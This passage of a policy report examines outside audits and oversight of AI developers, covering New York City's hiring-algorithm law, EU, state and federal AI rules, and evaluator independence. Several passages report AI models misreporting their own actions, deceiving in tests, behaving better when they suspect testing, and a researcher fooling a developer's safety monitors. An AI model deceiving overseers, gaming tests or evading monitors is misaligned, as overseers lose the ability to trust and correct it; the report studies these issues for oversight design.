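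A safety team could have the same problem. A regulator might want a complete record of a biological weapons test, while a biosecurity evaluator wants the most dangerous details left out of any file. Staff who can't satisfy both may put off writing the record until someone senior decides. Adding another evaluator that asks compatible questions should do less harm than leaving such a conflict unresolved. A single account holder can also cause the problem by making contradictory demands.

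### A legal duty with weak enforcement

New York City legally required outside audits of algorithms before most governments did. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, the city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, and must publish the results and notify applicants.

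*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test in which 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The searches took place in October and November 2023. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 with audit reports, 13 with notices to applicants, and 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

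About 5% of the employers published an audit, but the true compliance rate is unknown. The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces a human decision, for example because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Two companies could use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. "Null compliance" is the paper's term for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell a violation from an exemption.

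A later search found more audits but led to much the same conclusion. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, though that software does not always fall under the law. The city keeps no public register, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

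The published audits are also a weak test of bias. Their main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and US agencies generally treat anything lower as evidence of a problem. In the first set of audits, all but nine of 386 ratios were about 0.8 or higher. But Gerchick and colleagues found that the data lacked many applicants' race or sex, and that accounting for these applicants could often bring a tool's ratios below 0.8.

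Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can comply by publishing it, but the published result could help someone sue the employer under other discrimination laws. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The fines did little to change this calculation. They run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. If an employer thought it had a one in 100 chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost would be $5,475. A single discrimination case could cost far more, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the employer to stay silent.

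The chance of a fine was low because enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Only three of the 12 test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line reached the right place.

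More attention from the same officials might not have been enough. The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's team checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. An employer that noticed this would have had little reason to worry about the quality of its audit, whatever the law required.

The law still had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the tools even without enforcement. One of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up questions had stopped using them for jobs in New York but continued elsewhere. A legal duty can evidently change what cautious companies do before anyone has been fined. But a company that drops a tool also avoids the audit, so outsiders don't learn whether the tool was fair.

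Enforcement may now be changing. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and more reviews on its own initiative. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September 2026 the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash under city laws on delivery workers' pay. If employers start publishing more audits before the department penalises anyone under Local Law 144, that would be good evidence that a credible threat of enforcement affects compliance separately from the text of the law.

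The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. New York has many employers, most of which lease their hiring tools, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a missing safety report from one of them would be easy to notice. Also, no one asked the employers' staff whether they felt accountable. The problem of scope carries over better, because a developer that decides for itself whether a test result is serious, or whether a model is new enough to need another review, has much the same discretion as an employer deciding whether its software is covered.

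### Setting up the arrangement

The best use of legal power is probably to make sure that staff can't ignore a question. Threats of sanctions had the most consistent effect on whose demands civil servants put first, and an evaluator with a voluntary contract has little leverage when a launch is days away. The law or contract should specify which decisions it covers, and an outsider should be able to challenge the developer's interpretation. If the developer thinks a decision is exempt, it should have to file a short signed explanation. A missing report then means that someone has broken a rule, and an auditor can check any exemption the developer claims.

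The rules should also specify what happens after a bad result. New York's employers had to publish their audits but had no standard to meet, which gave them a reason to hide the audits. A developer that discloses a worrying test and delays a release should be treated better than one that leaves the test out of the file.

Follow-up can begin with small consequences, as long as staff believe they will happen. For instance, a question that staff have not answered after 10 working days could go to the head of safety, after 20 to the board committee, and after 30 onto a public list of unanswered questions. An evaluator without statutory powers can negotiate these steps into its contract before it starts work. The ministries in the seven-country survey seldom used their sanctions, but agency heads already knew that the ministry controlled their budgets and tasks. A new evaluator has no such history,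 so it will probably have to carry out the early steps at least once before staff take the later ones seriously.

Regular reporting was associated with higher scores on all three dimensions, and it is much easier to arrange than a new law. The people who made a release judgement should write the report themselves, not the legal department. Half a page after each judgement may be enough if it covers the result, the passing mark and the main reason for doubt. The account holder should reply every time, with either a question or its reason for accepting the judgement. The survey can't show that reporting makes staff feel more accountable, so the developer should introduce it for one team first and compare that team's questionnaire scores with another's.

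Whoever designs an oversight system should budget separately for expertise. If an auditor misses obvious flaws, the developer's staff will notice, and legal power won't restore their confidence in the auditor. New York learned how much its officials had missed only because another public body repeated their work, so the budget should pay for a second group to recheck a sample of the first group's reviews every year. A regulator that lacks technical staff could also let an evaluator question the developer, and the regulator could intervene when the developer doesn't answer. The evaluator would then have some of the regulator's power, and the regulator wouldn't need to match the evaluator's knowledge.

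Before the first review, all the account holders should compare their planned requests and settle any contradictions among themselves. If a regulator wants a full record and an evaluator wants part of it restricted, they can agree on a sealed annex that named officials may read. If they can't agree, the safety team needs a written rule on whose request comes first and a named person who can settle disputes within a day or two.

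## What current laws and pledges require developers to explain

Several laws now require developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety documents and report incidents, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. None of them requires any particular member of a safety team to answer an outsider's questions in person. The table shows these laws and pledges as of early December 2026.

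| Instrument | Who may ask | What the developer must show | When | What follows from failure | Must safety staff answer in person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Technical documentation, model evaluations, how it handles systemic risk | On request; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model or its withdrawal | No; lawyers may reply |
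| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The AI Office | A safety framework, a report justifying each release, outside evaluations | When the model goes on the market | The developer must show in another way that it meets the Act | No |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | A published framework, a report on each new model, incidents | Since 1 January 2026; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
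| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement with named contacts | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency; attorney general; a hired auditor | Much the same as New York, plus an annual audit of compliance | Disclosure from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No; a named contact receives inquiries |
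| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor or evaluator that the company picks; a board committee | That its safety controls work as intended | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit | No legal penalty | Not specified |

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

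The AI Office can now demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether a developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A developer can be fined for refusing access, giving a misleading answer or breaking the underlying rules. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

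The Act is less strict about who must answer. The people who legally represent the company supply the information, and its lawyers may do so on their behalf. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a formal request. Officials could ask the researchers to attend, but the Act gives them no express power to interview a particular employee.

Developers can show that they meet the Act by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Code comes closest of any current instrument to requiring developers to explain their reasoning for a release. A developer that signs must give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. The report must also explain how the company decided to release the model and whether outsiders' views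 influenced the decision. A lawyer could submit the report but would struggle to write it without the safety team's help.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as an existing model with acceptable risks, or safer. They can also go ahead without outside evaluators if they searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. Signatories must explain to the AI Office why they chose their evaluators, or why they had none. The appendix covers tests of the model but not interviews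 with the staff who interpret the results.

### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws place their main duties on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

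California's *SB 53* came first and has applied since January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act after the governor signed it, bringing it closer to California's law. Neither state requires an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere.

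A worrying test result does not necessarily count as an incident. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), deception by a model is reportable on its own only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deceptive behaviour that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in internal tests, so it probably would not have qualified. Developers also do not need to produce a transparency report for a model they never release. Illinois might still learn of such problems through the regular summaries it requires of risk from internal use.

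Illinois is the only one of the three to require an audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's main section, which includes the duty to follow their own frameworks. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

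The audit report must explain any material deviation from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. The Act gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary "materials", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The Act does not mention interviews, but an auditor could reasonably argue that it needs them because documents alone can't show whether a head of safety has real authority. It could add that the Act requires it to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and that auditors ordinarily question staff.

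State officials may see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The developer must also name a contact for government inquiries, who need not have run a safety test, and two backups.

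The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer that just meets the revenue threshold takes in in less than 18 hours. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may worry developers more.

Other states are working on rules for who may audit AI developers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for organisations that verify AI developers' claims. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. None of these measures requires developers to undergo an audit, but they could affect which auditors a company can hire.

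### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

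- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
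- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also does not specify what makes an auditor qualified or independent, how auditors should conduct tests, or whether the results will be public. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the rules for their own audits.

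The accord originally had no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's wording. By 31 December the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and will announce how they plan to introduce the controls. They have committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

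The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The auditor may also start a month before the company has the standards to audit against, and the board committee may review compliance before the auditor has found anything. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators may already cover part of its commitment, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", although the December statement mentions only an auditor.

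An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to let federal officials test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). These tests are voluntary too, and Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish the framework for them. Safety staff at participating companies may know what officials look for, but outsiders can't tell whether officials are asking the right questions.

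### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revision drops that provision, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that only a summary of the revision was available. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills would leave much of the checking to independent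 verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. This would probably bring safety staff into regular contact with officials. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer, but the department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. The bill would also override some state laws.

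### Auditing compliance or adequacy

An audit can ask whether a developer followed its own framework, or whether the framework was good enough to follow. Consider a developer whose framework permits a release if the model misreports its own actions in no more than 2% of test tasks. The safety team runs 1,000 tasks, finds 16 misreports, and recommends release because the rate is only 1.6%. (The example is invented.)

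A compliance auditor would pass the developer if the team ran the tests described in the framework, counted the misreports correctly and got the required approvals before the launch.

An adequacy auditor would ask how the company chose its 2% limit. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, a 1.6% rate means about 16,000 misreports daily. That might be tolerable if most are trivial and monitoring catches the rest, but not if the model manages a hospital's network. The auditor would also ask whether testing 1,000 tasks was enough. The 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4%, which is above the limit. It could be higher still if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

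The results of the two audits can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the team had found 23 misreports, and the company released the model anyway with new monitoring that caught nearly all of them. A compliance auditor would have to report a deviation, even if customers were safer than they would have been under the 2% rule.

Compliance audits are also vulnerable because developers write the rules they are audited against. Illinois lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model scored 2.3% could raise the limit to 3%, release the model and publish its reasons a few weeks later. The auditor could describe the change in its report but might not be able to call it a violation. It would have a stronger case if the company had misled the public, because Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading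 statements about catastrophic risk. If the test concerned such a risk, and the safety team had written that 3% was unsafe while the company was saying it was safe, the auditor could treat the company's statement as a breach.

The Illinois audit is mostly about compliance. The Act requires developers to describe their thresholds but does not set them. The accord's external auditor would also ask whether controls work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. By contrast, under the EU's Code, developers themselves assess both whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

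The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, went further. It would have required an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praised the bill for setting one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", while letting licensed verifiers compete to improve their methods. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved poor.

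It is harder to judge whether a framework is adequate than whether a developer follows it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor who rejects the 2% limit may have a different opinion from the safety team but no better evidence. Checking compliance still matters, because even a good framework is useless if the developer doesn't follow it.

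The safety team is much more likely to be asked whether a limit is adequate than whether the developer met it, because a compliance officer with access to the files can show that 16 is less than 20, but only the people who chose the limit can explain why it was 2% and not 1%.

### Mandates and flexible arrangements

The main argument for mandates is that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. A developer that delays a launch to satisfy an auditor may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal duty would apply to both. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government steps in. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and supports compulsory outside audits, though it has not endorsed the whole FRONTIER Act.

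Some legislators also want government reviews. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the National Security Agency review models before release. Government review makes the most sense for cyberattacks and weapons, where officials may hold classified information that private evaluators can't see. The case for it is weaker for questions such as how often a model misreports its work.

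The argument for flexible rules starts with how quickly the technology changes. A law that required one particular test of deception could become useless once models learned to recognise the test. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour letting companies design their own risk management, because companies hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

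Voluntary arrangements can also start sooner. The accord gave companies about three months from signature to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois allowed nearly 18 months before its audit duty begins. But an early start achieves little if the auditor has no deadline and no firm standard to audit against.

Audits also carry legal risk, which may make staff more guarded. Cooley warns that audit reports can become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. A court may be able to obtain a report even if the audit was voluntary.

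A law can require an audit and still let auditors decide how to test, and the National Law Review suggests that such a rule may stay useful longer than detailed technical requirements. The stronger objection to mandatory audits is that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the law leaves that decision to the developer, the audit may only confirm that the developer met its own standard. If a regulator sets the limit, it needs enough expertise to defend it. It also needs to enforce the audit requirement, as New York City's hiring law showed.

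Companies hiring auditors this month can use the contract, without waiting for Congress, to set a date for the first report and commit to finishing their internal standards before the audit begins. They can also use it to have the auditor assess whether at least one recent release decision was adequate as well as compliant, and record the safety team's explanation of where it set the limit.

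## Choosing evaluators whom staff will respect

The White House accord doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent, but safety staff will judge auditors for themselves. They are likely to respect someone who understands their work, doesn't depend on their employer, has a right to ask questions and has a record of fair and accurate findings. Few candidates meet all these criteria, because people who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked for a developer, and those with no ties to the industry may never have tested one.

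### What earns respect from technical staff

Evaluators' skills have to match the work they review. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. A biologist may be excellent at judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, but unable to tell whether the safety team tried hard enough to get that answer.

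Staff will also notice whether an evaluator keeps up with problems in testing. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who they believe is asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. An evaluator who accepts a company's internal test results without asking about this will probably lose some of the team's respect.

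It is easier to give evaluators authority than skill, since a law or contract can give any evaluator the right to ask questions. Evaluators need years to build a good record, and outsiders may struggle to check it. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system may behave differently today than when it passed a test last month, so a model's later misbehaviour doesn't prove that an earlier clean report was wrong.

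Findings that staff can reproduce are better evidence. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A safety team can check both claims, and the second makes the criticism seem fairer.

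Staff also need to know that an evaluator can keep a secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Former colleagues often have the most relevant skills but the weakest claim to independence. They may own stock in the developer and hold its assumptions about which risks matter. Evaluators can also form new ties. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo said that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks soon find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends.

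An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR admits in the report that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise, which gave participants a "silent exit option", and made METR slower to dispute redactions. It showed the companies a draft a week before publication to inform them, not to get their approval. This candour should raise METR's standing with staff. But METR can't do this work without the companies, and they can refuse to take part next time.

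### The kinds of evaluator available

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier model developers. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives several reasons to bring in outsiders: to confirm safety claims, to add independent methods and to supplement the company's expertise. These purposes call for different evaluators. An accounting firm might confirm that a team followed its own procedure but have little to add on how to test for deception.

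| Kind | Main strength | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Public standing; possible access to classified information | Taxpayers | Hiring and keeping specialists |
| Specialist research groups | Skill in testing frontier models | Varies; METR relies on donors | Small teams; access depends on developers |
| Commercial AI auditors | Formal audit methods applied to AI | Usually the client | Need for repeat business |
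| Accounting and consulting firms | Experience of checking records and controls | Usually the client | Little experience of frontier models |

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test models before release. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access any customer has, but that a few government institutes have seen internal documents or models' written reasoning. They also think that most governments will struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

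Government institutes are independent of developers but not of politics. The UK, the US and the EU are among the ten members of what used to be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its new name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), it now concentrates on the science of measurement. That should improve members' tests, but it doesn't commit them to judging a company's decisions.

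METR publishes the most useful information about its own staffing and funding. It lists 25 technical staff and has worked with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Even if those staff only reviewed these companies, there would be five people for each, and METR also does its own research. METR is funded by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free computing credit (tokens) from the companies, which it would have to pay to replace.

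METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. A developer that hires METR and also works with the UK institute therefore shouldn't treat them as wholly separate checks. METR names its main donors but not how much each gave. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, is a better model. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such figures let readers see whether an organisation could afford to upset its largest donor.

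Apollo Research and Redwood Research are more specialised. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and Redwood for ways to control models that might. Either could judge work in its own field better than most generalists, but a full audit would also need people who understand information security and company governance.

Commercial auditors and accounting firms bring established procedures. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of things other than financial accounts. BABL sells AI audits, so it has an interest in this recommendation. Still, the standard is useful because it separates the party that commissions an audit from the party under examination, so a regulator or other outsider can commission one.

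Accounting firms have long experience examining confidential records, but Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They suggest that large firms team up with AI specialists, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. They also want funders to pay for regularly published figures on how much auditing the field can handle, which would make auditing organisations much easier to compare.

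### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state had required certain polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit since 1996. Auditors measured pollution on three visits and sent a report to the regulator, which could strike off an auditor for false reporting. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

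Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

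- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

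The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. The auditors had put 93% of readings for airborne particles within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still made some false reports, since 39% of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution when the central fund paid it, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

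Factories under the new system also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall.

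The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and many of them still exceeded the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

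Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, so the pay probably helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checked them, and auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business if plants could choose whom to hire.

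AI developers could copy much of this. A central fund could pay evaluators a fixed fee, and a separate body could assign them at random. That body would have to draw from evaluators qualified for the particular job, because there are far fewer evaluators than there were auditors in Gujarat. Assignments should probably also last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work, where a new auditor needs time to learn about the client.

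Rechecking is harder with AI models, which can give different results each time. In the earlier example, a developer's model misreported its actions in 16 of 1,000 tasks. If another evaluator repeats the test and finds 22, the difference could easily be chance, but a result of 30 would be harder to explain that way. Measurement can't settle whether the company was right to release the model, but a second evaluator can read the same file and reach a conclusion before seeing the first one's.

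### How training and familiarity affect what auditors find

Auditors' backgrounds matter as well as their pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that bought from the factories. The study compared different teams' audits of the same factory. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, such as child labour or blocked fire exits.

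Audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house course their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no significant difference. More experienced teams recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before.

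All-female teams recorded about 0.35 more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded nearly half a violation more. The study cannot establish why. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that the factories' mostly female workers spoke more openly to female auditors, an explanation that may not apply at an AI developer.

These differences are small, and a longer list of violations isn't necessarily more accurate. Nobody repeated these audits the way the engineering colleges repeated those in Gujarat. The company also didn't assign teams at random, but it chose them mainly by language and availability, which makes bias less likely.

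The finding on training is the most useful for AI. It suggests asking what an evaluator's staff have learned about this kind of review and giving less weight to their degrees. The finding on returning auditors is awkward because a safety team may well respect an evaluator more once the evaluator knows the company's systems. One compromise is to replace the lead evaluator every two or three years and keep one team member from the previous review.

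### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for frontier AI. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that could gain business from these proposals, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, but many of the proposed rules would also restrict evaluators.

One proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under review and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would first have to complete a waiting period. If that period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. AEF-1, a standard published by a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that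 depends on the result.

Fixed payment doesn't secure an evaluator's independence if the developer can hire someone else next year. In other industries, auditors often see a threat to their independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An evaluator funded equally by the accord's six signatories, with no other income, would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may not suit a market with so few clients, and wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay evaluators. Both the accord and the Illinois law still let each company pick its own auditor.

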